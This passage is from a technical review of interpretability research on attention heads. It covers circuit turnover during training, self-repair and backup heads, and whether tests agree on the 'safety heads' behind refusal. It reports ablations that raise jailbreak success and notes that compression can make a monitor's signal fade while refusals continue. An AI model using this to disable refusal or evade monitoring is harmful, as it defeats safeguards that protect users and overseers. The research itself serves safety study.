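Two of the ten runs had loss spikes, which are sudden training failures. In one of them, 12 neurons accounted for half of the effect at the subject before the spike, and none of them was in the corresponding set at the end of training. The model's accuracy on the task barely fell, so even the steadier parts of a circuit can evidently be replaced.

### The same pattern outside Pythia

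*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) examines induction heads in Pythia 1B and in two models from another family, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. All three could do induction early in training, but the first set of induction heads had a Jaccard index of only about 0.3 with the final set. This figure can mislead because the sets are tiny. OLMo 1B started with one induction head, kept it and gained two more, which gives an index of 0.33 even though no head lost its role.

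The other two models did lose strong induction heads, and Xu used ablation to find out what became of them. In Pythia 1B, three early heads turned into attention sinks, which attend to the first token regardless of the text. Disabling them lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points when the circuit had just formed but had no effect by the end of training. In OLMoE, head 6-1 stopped attending like an induction head and became a duplicate-token head. Disabling it still lowered accuracy by 3 points at the end of training, when accuracy on this artificial test was only about 4% to 5%. Detecting a repeat is one of the steps in induction, so the head had moved to a different step of the same algorithm. A search based only on attention patterns would have missed its continuing role in induction.

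Factual recall may involve even more turnover. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) traced which heads contribute when OLMo-7B completes statements such as "Canada has the capital city of". Heads that contributed to all kinds of tokens stayed fairly consistent, as did the MLPs. Heads that contributed only to the answers for particular facts changed most. Even at the last checkpoint before the final model, the overlap between these heads and those in the final model was 0.2. However, that checkpoint came after 838 billion tokens and the final model after 2.7 trillion, so the heads had plenty of time to change. The categories are also mutually exclusive, so a head that begins to contribute to a broader range of tokens leaves the fact-specific group even if it still contributes to the same facts.

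### How much of the movement is noise

Some apparent turnover may come from the search method. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that EAP-IG, the method behind the circuits of Tigges and colleagues, can return noticeably different circuits for the same model when run on a new sample of similar prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that changing both how EAP-IG combines scores across prompts and which activations it substitutes cut the overlap between circuits in one Llama model to 0.086. Tigges and colleagues kept their method fixed, but they used only 70 prompts for the indirect-object task, so small changes in their circuits' membership deserve little weight.

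The handover in Pythia-1b is much harder to dismiss. Yao and colleagues measured each head's effect directly, and the scores of heads 15-7 and 13-7 moved steadily in opposite directions over several checkpoints, which noise would be unlikely to produce.

Another finding by Wu, Tonin and Cevher is harder to reconcile with this view. When GPT-2 small matches verbs to subjects, the circuits for different sentence templates fall into two groups, with almost no overlap between the groups. A model may therefore have no single circuit for a task, even a simple one. Researchers who follow a function through training with only one kind of prompt could miss a change in how the model handles other kinds.

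### Whether refusal has an algorithm to preserve

Tigges and colleagues could check three links in the indirect-object circuit because Wang and colleagues had already described them. Refusal has no equally detailed description. Zhou and colleagues identified heads whose removal makes a model comply with harmful requests, but that doesn't establish what each head passes on or which components receive it. Researchers can therefore test whether some head still affects refusal in a new version of a model, but not yet whether the model refuses through the same steps.

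Refusal may also involve several algorithms. The indirect-object task has one correct answer, which a simple rule can find. A harmful request may be obvious from a single word, or only from several innocent-looking sentences together, and a model might well use different heads for the two cases. If so, retraining could preserve one mechanism for refusal and weaken the other. Tigges and colleagues think it "very possible" that harder tasks, which allow more solutions, would show different trends, and they did not study fine-tuning.

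The general argument should still apply to refusal to some extent. Developers train models to refuse and don't care which heads are responsible, so there is no obvious reason for training to favour the old heads when others would work equally well. I am more confident that refusal survives retraining than that the model still produces it by the same steps.

### Why both views can be right

The two views mostly describe different amounts of training. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 50,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each. That is 50 million tokens, or less than 0.02% of the tokens used to pretrain a Pythia model. Head 4-6 of Pythia-160m, one of the clearest examples of a head that lost its role, was a name-mover for about 26 billion tokens, roughly 500 times as many. Heads could change roles throughout pretraining and still change very little during an ordinary fine-tuning run.

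Fine-tuning also starts after pretraining, when many circuits have already stabilized. In Pythia-1b, head 13-7 ranked first within the first 13% of training and at every later checkpoint that Yao and colleagues report. The circuits that Tigges and colleagues found also grew more similar to their final versions as training went on. Developers usually make smaller updates towards the end of pretraining, which may partly explain this stability. But some roles still move late in pretraining, as the change from head 5-9 to head 11-0 shows.

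The retrieval heads of Hunyuan-A13B fall somewhere between the two views. Most of the top 30 stayed in the top 30 through another 200 billion tokens of training, but several dropped out. A developer who continues pretraining on that scale should expect some of the original heads to drop out, but after brief fine-tuning a developer can reasonably start by checking the old ones.

Token count is only a rough guide to how far heads move, though. Ordinary text rarely gives a model a reason to change how it refuses, while safety training can target refusal in every example. A few million tokens of safety training might therefore move the heads behind refusal further than billions of tokens of web pages. The loss spikes in Pythia-410m show that a short disturbance can reorganize a circuit that had been stable for most of training.

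## The view that other components can replace a head

Unlike the first two views, which compare a model before and after training, the third starts from an effect within a single unchanged model. When researchers disable a head that has a clear function, the model often performs that function almost as well as before, because later components change their output and partly compensate. Researchers call this self-repair. If it is strong enough, no single head is indispensable, and a fine-tuned model could lose one of its safety heads and still refuse harmful requests much as before.

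### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair while tracing the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. Three name-mover heads do most of the copying of the correct name, but disabling all three did little harm to the model's answers because eight other heads that had contributed little before began to copy the name. Wang and colleagues called these backup name-movers and suspected that they arose from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step and so favors redundancy.

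In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, which had been trained without dropout. They used 1,209 prompts that stop just before a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays, and ablated one attention layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. In their examples, one later attention layer then contributed much more to the answer, which they called the Hydra effect, while most of the others barely changed. When they ablated middle layers, this response and a change in the later MLPs together restored about 70% of what the answer had lost.

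These ablations removed whole layers, so they do not show that a model can compensate for the loss of a single head. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual heads on ordinary text rather than a narrow task, and found self-repair in several model families and sizes.

### How to measure self-repair

A model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. A head can change the logit of the correct token in two ways. Its output stays in the residual stream until the end, where it raises or lowers the logit by an amount that researchers can calculate while holding everything else fixed. This is the head's direct effect (DE). The output also changes what later heads and MLPs do. Ablation captures both, so Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the difference:

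$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating it reduces its direct effect to zero. If nothing else changed, the logit would fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the network has made up 60% of the loss. Self-repair is negative if the logit falls by more than 0.5, which means that later components depended on the head's output.

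Rushing and Nanda tested this in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training text, replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. For many heads, the logit fell by less than the head's direct effect on it. This included heads in the last layer, even though no later heads or MLPs could compensate for them.

### Where the repair comes from

The explanation for the last layer is LayerNorm, a step that rescales the residual vector before the model computes its logits. It divides the vector by a factor *S* that is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller factor, *S′*, and everything that remains counts for more:

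$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

If the correct token has a logit of 10, the head's direct effect was 0.5, and *S*/*S′* is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the loss, even though no other component has replaced the head. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they had to cap extreme values to get a usable figure and treat it only as a rough guide. Rescaling also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, zeroing its output reduced the scale factor on every token they examined, while replacing it with the head's output on other text did so on 91% of tokens.

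A second source of repair is a reduction in erasure, researchers' term for the way some neurons in late MLPs partly cancel what earlier heads have written. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and these neurons respond by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both contributions. The logit then falls by only 0.3, so self-repair is 0.7. A few neurons can account for much of this repair. In Llama-7B, whose final MLP has 11,008 neurons, a single neuron often compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. But the neurons involved vary with the text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten largest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens tested.

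Attention heads can oppose each other in the same way. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains the main role of head 10-7 in GPT-2 small. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components tend to predict "love" again because it has just appeared. Head 10-7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the model more likely to predict "war". This copy suppression accounts for about 77% of the head's effect on ordinary text. In the indirect-object task, the head lowers the correct name's logit because the name-movers are copying that name from the prompt. When researchers disable the name-movers, the head has less to suppress, and the correct name's logit partly recovers. Head 10-7 and a similar head, 11-10, produced 39% of the self-repair in this task.

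McDougall and colleagues found that the name-movers' output makes the backup heads attend less to the name. Without that output, the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it. Rushing and Nanda speculate that several heads can do the same job, and that the first to do it leaves a signal in the residual stream that stops the others from repeating it. In support of this, they found that backup heads start to copy names if they receive the version of the residual stream that the name-movers read. However, they report anecdotally that induction heads don't seem to have such replacements.

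### How complete and reliable it is

Self-repair is rarely complete. In Chinchilla 7B, compensation was on average smaller than the loss for every layer past the thirteenth. Rushing and Nanda likewise found that ablating a head usually left a small but noticeable drop. Researchers looking for circuits can usually still find the main components, because a few tend to be far more important than the rest and stand out even when ablation understates their effect. Researchers are more likely to misjudge borderline components because of self-repair.

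Compensation also varies widely around these averages. For one head in Pythia-410M, the model compensated for almost none of the loss on some tokens and overcompensated on others, where disabling the head improved the prediction. For some heads with a substantial direct effect, there was no clear relationship between that effect and the damage from ablation. An engineer therefore can't assume that a model that compensates for a head on one set of prompts will do so on another.

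Some self-repair may be an artefact of ablation, and a model's response to a zeroed head may be weak evidence of how it would respond to a head that fine-tuning has gradually weakened. The LayerNorm effect is the clearest example, since it depends on how much an ablation shortens the residual vector.

### Finding heads that matter only after a failure

Backup heads are hard to find because they do little until something else fails. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head in any test that examines each head separately in the intact model. Their method therefore ablates each candidate twice:

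1. Disable the candidate in the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Disable a chosen set of main heads.
3. Disable the candidate as well, and measure the further change.
4. Score the candidate by how much larger the second change is than the first.

A head scores zero if it matters equally whether the main heads are present or absent, however important it is. Backup heads score highly because their importance depends on the main heads being absent.

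Gong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small, with the three name-movers as the main set and the eight known backups as the heads to find among 141 candidates. It ranked the backups with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.60 for ordinary single ablation and 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. The average precision, which is 1 when every backup ranks above every other head, was 0.56, because with so few backups among so many candidates, even this AUROC leaves some false positives near the top of the list. To check that the result didn't come from damage in general, they disabled other sets of three heads, which harmed the model by a similar amount, and the AUROC fell to 0.40.

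Disabling all three name-movers reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the backups' combined contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues also held the backups at their original outputs, the lead shrank by a further 0.57, so the backups' response was helping to preserve the answer.

The evidence from other tasks and models is weaker. Across twelve tests involving four types of head, the method's scores agreed with a separate measure of repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In each of eight other models, adding the heads it selected to an incomplete induction circuit worked better than adding random heads, but it worked better than adding the next-strongest induction heads in only five. The method can find backup heads in a well-studied circuit, but it isn't yet a dependable way to list them in an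 unfamiliar one.

### Repair or standing opposition

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that some components continually oppose a signal in the intact model, and that ablation merely reveals this opposition by removing the signal. On their account, much of what looks like repair is therefore not a response to damage.

An ordinary ablation can't distinguish this from a backup that switches on, because it compares only two states. Ahmad and colleagues instead varied the signal gradually, in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The dose, λ, describes how those neurons are set. At λ = 1 they have their normal values, and at λ = −1 they have their values for the opposite statement. At λ = 0 they are halfway between the two,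 so they carry no information about which statement is correct.

If a later component switched on only after a failure, its contribution would stay flat and then rise. If it always responded in proportion to the signal, its contribution *E* would follow a straight line:

$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the signal is neutral, and γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. A component with a negative γ acts as a counterweight to the signal. One neuron in Qwen2.5-7B has a fitted line of about −1.78 − 1.16λ for true statements. It works against the correct verdict by 2.94 logits in the intact model, by 1.78 when the signal is neutral, and by 0.62 when the signal is reversed. In an ablation study, this neuron would appear to repair the damage, though it works against the correct verdict at all three settings.

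Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Straight lines fitted at three doses also predicted results at doses in between fairly well, but Ahmad and colleagues report that a slightly curved line predicted them better. The evidence therefore supports a smooth response rather than an exactly linear one, which still counts against a sudden switch in the components they tested.

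They repeated the experiment on the indirect-object circuit, varying the signal from two of the name-movers. Ten later heads in the published circuit could receive this signal. Seven of them, including several backup name-movers, followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The slope for head 10-7, the copy-suppression head, was seven times as steep as for any other head.

This result conflicts with Gong and colleagues' findings less than it seems to. In both studies, backup heads contributed more as the name-movers' signal weakened, and Gong and colleagues also saw the response grow as they disabled more name-movers. The two studies differ mainly on whether to call the backups dormant. In the intact model, the backups already contributed 0.57 logits in favour of the correct name, so they were not entirely dormant as a group. But because that contribution was positive, "opposition"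 also describes them poorly and fits head 10-7 much better.

Another difference is that Gong and colleagues removed the name-movers' output completely, whereas Ahmad and colleagues changed only which name it favoured. If backup heads respond to a sign that no head has copied a name yet, Ahmad and colleagues' method might not trigger them fully, which could make copy suppression look more dominant than it is when a head really fails. Reducing the whole output to zero in steps would help to settle this.

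### Larger models may repair less

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence against relying on self-repair. In each of six Pythia models, they disabled enough name-copying heads to remove a direct contribution of about 0.8 logits, then measured how far the correct name's lead fell. They repeated the test while holding the main backup heads, alone or together with the copy-suppression heads, at their original outputs.

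| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Fall in the lead | Fall with backups held fixed | Fall with both held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The three smaller models compensated completely, and the lead grew slightly. In the 12-billion-parameter model, about two thirds of the loss reached the output. One reason is that its copy-suppression heads subtracted only about 0.2 logits from the lead in the intact model, compared with 1.1 in the smallest, so there was less suppression to remove. Its backup heads still helped, as the fourth column shows, but the combined response of all the remaining heads was small. Gupta and colleagues suggest that some of those responses may cancel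 each other out.

Size can't be the only factor, since Chinchilla 7B restored about 70% of its loss when recalling facts and Pythia-6.9B restored about a third in this task. The Chinchilla experiment also differed in that it removed whole layers. Still, the trend within one family makes it risky to assume that a large model has good replacements for its safety heads because a small one does.

### Whether refusal repairs itself

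Researchers have rarely measured self-repair in refusal by comparing direct effects with ablation. The most suggestive evidence comes from *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025), which decomposes the residual streams of instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B into thousands of features, each a pattern that is active on only some inputs. Most of the features it identifies as critical to refusal were inactive when the model read the harmful request normally. They still affected the result once other features were suppressed, which suggests that they had become active and were helping to maintain the refusal. This resembles the behaviour of backup name-movers, but it doesn't show which heads, if any, were responsible.

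Refusal also seems to have some redundancy, at least in some models. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) found in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* that 28% to 48% of the attention layers and MLPs they considered accounted for nearly all of an intervention's effect on refusal. The remaining components had almost no effect in Gemma-2-2B and Phi-4-mini, but a noticeable one in Qwen3-4B and Mistral Small. Redundancy differs from self-repair, though, because two components might both support refusal all the time without either changing when the other fails.

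Some results that look like self-repair have other possible explanations. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) examined heads that contribute to refusing both harmful requests and questions the model lacks the knowledge to answer. Ablating these heads had small, inconsistent effects on the internal signal for refusal, sometimes strengthening it slightly. Other components may have compensated, or the heads may never have mattered much. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), a study of reasoning models, mentions self-repair as one limit on what ablation can achieve. But disabling about 3% of heads, chosen because they suppress refusal, cut harmful outputs to below 10%, so any compensation was far from complete.

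There is also evidence that part of the pathway has no effective backup. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) reports that removing heads that detect harmful content steadily reduced the contribution of later heads that produce the refusal, and that removing the neurons between them reduced it even more. If other components had fully replaced the detectors, the later heads should have contributed as much as before.

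When Zhou and colleagues disabled single heads in Llama-2-7b-chat, the model complied with far more harmful requests, which is an even clearer problem for the claim that no head is essential. Head 2-26, which had the largest effect, is near the start of the network, whereas most measurements of self-repair concern heads in later layers that contribute directly to the answer. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers have almost no direct effect, but that ablating them does great damage because so much of the later computation depends on them. Self-repair may therefore compensate better for the loss of a head that helps to produce a refusal than for the loss of one that detects the harm. This is a guess, as none of these studies compared the two directly.

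### When ablating a head changes nothing

If disabling a head leaves refusals unchanged, the head may be unused, or other components may have compensated for its loss. In GPT-2 small, three name-mover heads account for most of the direct effect on which name the model chooses, but disabling them reduces the correct name's lead over the alternative by only 11%. A small change therefore doesn't establish that a head is unused. Researchers can check for compensation by also calculating the head's direct effect, or by disabling the head together with its likely backups.

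This also complicates any comparison of safety heads before and after fine-tuning. Suppose head 14-7 has the same role in both models, but training has strengthened its backups. Ablating it will then do less damage in the new model, and it may drop out of the top ten. There is some evidence that training can strengthen backups.

*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) tracks a model during fine-tuning on the indirect-object task and reports that self-repair for name-mover head 9-9 grew steadily during much of the training. This finding covers one head on one narrow task, but it means that when heads are ranked by ablation, changes in the list can overstate how much the heads themselves have changed.

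### When refusals continue but the monitor's signal fades

Self-repair can also hide a problem from an engineer who checks only the model's answers. Gupta and colleagues quantized only the weights of ten name-copying heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits. These heads had supplied much of the model's preference for the correct name. Their direct contribution to that name fell by 1.70 logits, but the name's lead fell by only 0.54, from about 4.3 to 3.8, so the model still strongly preferred it.

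This test used a deliberately poor quantization setting, so a well-calibrated one should do less damage. A monitor's score also wouldn't necessarily fall in proportion to the heads' direct contribution, because the monitor may read a different part of their output. But if a monitor did depend on the weakened signal, its score could fall below the alarm threshold while the model kept refusing as usual. A developer who tested only the refusal rate after compressing a model would miss this, so the monitor needs to be tested separately on the compressed version.

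## Do different tests find the same safety heads?

Researchers identify safety heads with several different tests, which can disagree about a single unchanged model, yet the three views all assume that each model has one definite set. In Llama-2-7b-chat, for example, Zhou and colleagues found that head 2-26 mattered most, while Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, found that heads 12-0, 12-1, 16-0 and 16-30 consistently ranked near the top. If one team had studied the model before fine-tuning and the other afterwards, the safety heads would have appeared to move at least ten layers.

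### What each test measures

The Ships score that Zhou and colleagues used is based on ablation, which captures a head's influence by every route. It can therefore identify an early head such as 2-26, which has to act through later layers. But the score depends on how researchers disable the head, and it can underrate a head if other components compensate for its loss. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) gives a possible example of such compensation in GPT-2's indirect-object task. Most scoring methods agreed about the main heads, but head 9-6, one of the three name-movers, ranked high under some methods and near the bottom under others, including direct interventions.

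Huang and colleagues instead measured what each head writes. They took the refusal direction *r*, which is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and scored each head by how much of its output lies along it:

$$s_h=\frac{|O_h\cdot r|}{\lVert r\rVert}$$

Here *O_h* is what head *h* adds to the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. A high score shows that the head writes along the refusal direction, but not that the model needs the head to do so. The score also leaves out any effect a head has by passing information to later components, so head 2-26 could be important and still score close to zero. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* found that, in the Llama and Qwen models it examined, the heads that scored highest on a similar measure were concentrated in the last fifth of the layers.

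Because the formula takes an absolute value, a head that pushes against refusal scores as highly as one that pushes towards it. Keeping the sign would distinguish the two, but it wouldn't show how much a component matters. Siu and colleagues found two MLPs in Qwen3-4B that write against the refusal direction, yet removing them still changed the attack success rate (ASR) by about 0.1.

A ranking of this kind may also have no natural cut-off. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured how much each head in OLMo-3-7B contributes to the refusal signal just before the model answers. The largest contributor, head 16-23, accounted for 11.7% of the heads' total and the top ten for 45%, but it took 67 heads to reach 80%. When contributions are this spread out, the tenth and eleventh heads probably differ very little. A slight change in the model could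 swap them, and a top-ten list would then show one safety head as lost.

A third test measures where heads attend. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (Srivastava and Panda, 2026) scored each head by the share of its attention that goes to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) while the model generates its answer. This is a sensible way to find candidates, because a model has to attend to those instructions to follow them. However, a head that spread its attention evenly would get a score equal to the system prompt's share of the text, and one that always attended to the first token could score close to the maximum.

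Attention patterns can still help identify safety-relevant heads. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) studied reasoning models with their reasoning switched off and identified heads that attended strongly to the empty reasoning section when the request was harmful. Removing these heads weakened the model's internal refusal signal more than removing random heads did. A probe measured this signal, so the result doesn't directly show how often the model refused.

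The last test compares inputs on which an attack works with inputs on which it doesn't. Park, Park and Kang (*ASGuard*, 2025) did this for one type of jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. They kept the heads that were important mainly when the jailbreak succeeded. The failed cases used the same jailbreak, so the comparison should have excluded heads that merely react to its wording. Zeroing the remaining heads reduced the jailbreak's success rate by 4 to 13 percentage points in four models, compared with 1 or 2 points for random heads.

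These heads help the attack, so disabling them makes the model safer, whereas disabling head 2-26 makes it comply more often. Both kinds of head are "safety-relevant", but there is no reason to expect them to be the same heads. A list based on one attack also may not apply to other attacks. Huang and colleagues found that different attacks weakened different heads in Llama-2-7b-chat, and one attack almost silenced head 12-1 while strengthening head 16-15.

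### Two ablations, two answers

Even with the same criterion, the choice of ablation can change the result. Besides flattening a head's attention, Zhou and colleagues tried multiplying its value matrix by a tiny number. This shrinks the head's output to almost zero, so it is practically the same as zero ablation.

The table shows how much each method raised ASR, averaged over groups of one to five heads that the dataset-level search had chosen.

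| Model | Harmful requests from | Flattening | Scaling down the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | Malicious Instruct | +0.68 | +0.02 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | JailbreakBench | +0.63 | 0.00 |
| Vicuna-7b-v1.5 | Malicious Instruct | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| Vicuna-7b-v1.5 | JailbreakBench | +0.33 | +0.08 |

For Llama-2-7b-chat, a handful of heads appears essential to refusal under one method, but removing a handful appears to have no effect under the other. The gap was smaller when the researchers chose heads separately for each request. On Malicious Instruct, flattening those heads raised ASR by 0.46 and scaling them raised it by 0.22. For Vicuna on the same dataset, scaling raised ASR slightly more than flattening did.

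The two methods' top-ten lists for Llama-2-7b-chat also barely overlapped, and the lists from scaling varied more between datasets. Each method seems to have disabled only the heads it had selected, so the table mixes the effects of ablation and selection. A cleaner experiment would scale down the output of the heads that flattening selected and flatten the heads that scaling selected.

Zhou and colleagues see this contrast as support for their view that safety heads are feature extractors. They also suggest that redundancy in the model may hide the importance of some heads when scaling removes their output. But if the model refuses just as well without a head's output, it doesn't strictly need that output. Flattening may do harm by replacing it with something misleading. For example, if a head normally attends to the first token and writes very little, flattening would make it write an average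 of the whole prompt, which later layers have never had to process. Li and Janson separated this second effect from the loss of information.

Flattening most other heads in Llama-2-7b-chat had almost no effect, so general damage can't explain the result of flattening head 2-26. It is still unclear whether refusal depends on what this head normally contributes or is just easy to disrupt through it.

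Ablation methods don't always disagree so much. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on mathematical word problems with the same five heads disabled in two ways. Zeroing the heads reduced performance by about 41%, and mean ablation reduced it by about 36%. But both methods remove whatever a head had picked out from the particular prompt, whereas a flattened head still passes on a blurred version of the text.

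### Whether results from newer models contradict this

Srivastava and Panda zeroed up to 20 of the heads that attend most to the system prompt in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. At most one of each model's 39 to 50 refusals turned into compliance, a rate of about 0.03 or less. This agrees with a study in which scaling down a single head's output raised attack success rate (ASR) by 0.02. Flattening a single head's attention in that study raised ASR by about 0.6, but zeroing a head is more like scaling down its output.

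The studies agree only loosely, however, because they used different models, prompts and ways of choosing heads. Zhou and colleagues left out the system prompt because it adds protection beyond what the model has learned, while Srivastava and Panda used one and selected the heads that read it. Many chat models refuse harmful requests without any system prompt, so a model could lose every head that reads those instructions and still refuse because of its training. The null result would then be expected even if the heads do exactly what their scores suggest.

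Srivastava and Panda think the rest of the network compensates for the missing heads. Such self-repair is possible, but they didn't measure it. Zeroing 20 random heads flipped no refusals either, so the result is just as consistent with the selected heads having little direct role. The samples are also small. Mistral-7B had only 39 refusals to test, so the true flip rate could be as high as about 13%, though this is still far below the effect of flattening in Llama-2-7b-chat.

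Zeroing heads can still break refusal in at least one newer model, despite the null result. Huang and colleagues also masked heads' outputs in Llama-3-8B, choosing the heads that wrote most along the refusal direction for each prompt. Harmful answers became much more common as they masked more heads, and with 50 masked, the model gave a detailed answer to a request it had previously refused. Fifty heads is about 5% of the model's total, so some of the effect could come from general damage. In Qwen-7B, masking 200 heads turned 46% of the answers into vague replies about not understanding the question.

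The findings don't really contradict each other, but the evidence has a gap. The most useful next experiment would be to select heads in Llama-3-8B with Ships and flatten them, using Zhou and colleagues' prompts. If ASR hardly changed, that would be good evidence that Llama-2-7b-chat is unusual.

### A head can pass three tests and fail a fourth

Most claims about a head's role rest on showing that the model's behaviour depends on it, that a probe can read relevant information from it, or that restoring its activation repairs the damage from ablating it. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, added a harder test. If a head carries an instruction such as "add these", copying its activation into a prompt that asks for subtraction should push the model towards adding.

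He ran the test on three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using simple questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. One of the clearest cases was Qwen2.5-7B on sums with clock times. Ablating five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, which cut its probability to about 15% of the original value. On other kinds of question, the log-probability fell by at most 0.486. Restoring the leading head, 0-0, at the prompt's tokens reversed 82% of the damage, and probes could identify the type of task from the selected heads.

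Quirke then copied the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209, but when both prompts asked for the same operation, the log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.338. The activation therefore carried general information about the source prompt, with no sign that it carried the operation in particular. In the main results, Quirke lists eight heads or sets of heads that passed the first three tests, and all eight failed this one.

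These heads may still carry a transferable instruction despite the failures. The full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type. Quirke also checked the method on an internal state that other researchers had already shown to be transferable. Inserting that state raised success from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for something else. The method may therefore be too weak to override a clear instruction.

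None of these tasks involved safety, but the same problem applies to refusal. If ablating a head stops a model from refusing, the head might carry information that the request is harmful, or general context that the model needs to understand the request at all. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis* reports a test close to the transfer test. Copying its five highest-scoring heads into prompts that should not trigger a refusal strengthened the internal signal for refusal more than copying random heads did. This result is encouraging, but to rule out the explanation Quirke found, researchers would also need to copy the same heads from other harmless prompts and check whether the model actually refuses.

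### One random control is not enough

Researchers often control for general damage with a single set of random heads, which can mislead. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) ablated induction heads in Pythia 1B and compared the effect with ablating the same number of random heads in each layer. The intact model scored 4% on an artificial test of induction. Ablating one random set raised its accuracy to 36%.

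Eight further random sets averaged 8% and ranged from 0.65% to 28%. Xu could not find a consistent reason for the first result and attributes it to variation between draws. Taken alone, that result would have implied that the heads in the first set had been suppressing most of the model's ability. In OLMo 1B, all eight new draws fell between 0.75% and 1.95%, close to the intact model's 1%, so one draw would have been enough for that model, although it took several to establish this.

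Xu recommends drawing at least five random sets of heads when a random control has a large or surprising effect. Even with five, selected heads that were no different from random ones would do more damage than every random set one time in six. It takes 19 random sets to reduce that chance to one in 20.

Random damage can also affect refusal. *SafeEvo* (2026) zeroed roughly 8,000 to 10,000 MLP entries chosen for their apparent role in safety in three models, and compared this with zeroing one random selection of the same size.

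| Model | Refusals, intact | Selected entries removed | Random entries removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 55% | 0% | 38% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 61% | 1% | 23% |
| Mistral-7B | 36% | 1% | 42% |

The selected entries clearly matter more than the random ones, but in Qwen, damaging random entries still cut refusals by 38 percentage points, compared with 60 for the selected ones. These figures don't carry over to five or ten attention heads, because the entries are parts of MLPs and there are thousands of them. But the figures do show that a fall in refusals after ablation is weak evidence by itself.

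### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

To find out whether fine-tuning has changed a model's safety heads, researchers should test both versions with the same prompts (including any system prompt and the template around each request), selection criterion, number of heads on the list and ablation method. Otherwise, a change in procedure could produce a difference as large as the one between flattening and scaling, and researchers could mistake it for an effect of fine-tuning.

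The measured effect on safety also depends on how answers are scored. Zhou and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any word from a list that included "However" and "illegal", so a harmful answer with a caveat could count as safe. Huang and colleagues used a separate model as the judge. In the Llama-3-8B results from *SafeEvo*, random damage reduced explicit refusals from 55% to 38%, but the share of answers that a judge model classified as harmful rose only from 48% to 49%.

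Each version also needs its own random controls, because fine-tuning might make a model more fragile in general. Ablating the old safety heads would then do more damage in the new version even if their role hadn't changed.

Finally, researchers need to know how much the list of safety heads varies when the model doesn't change. They can search the original model twice with different samples of prompts and count the heads that appear on both lists. If, for example, those lists share six of their ten heads, and the lists from the original and fine-tuned models also share six, the comparison gives no evidence that fine-tuning changed which heads are on the list.

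## Does further training change which heads matter?

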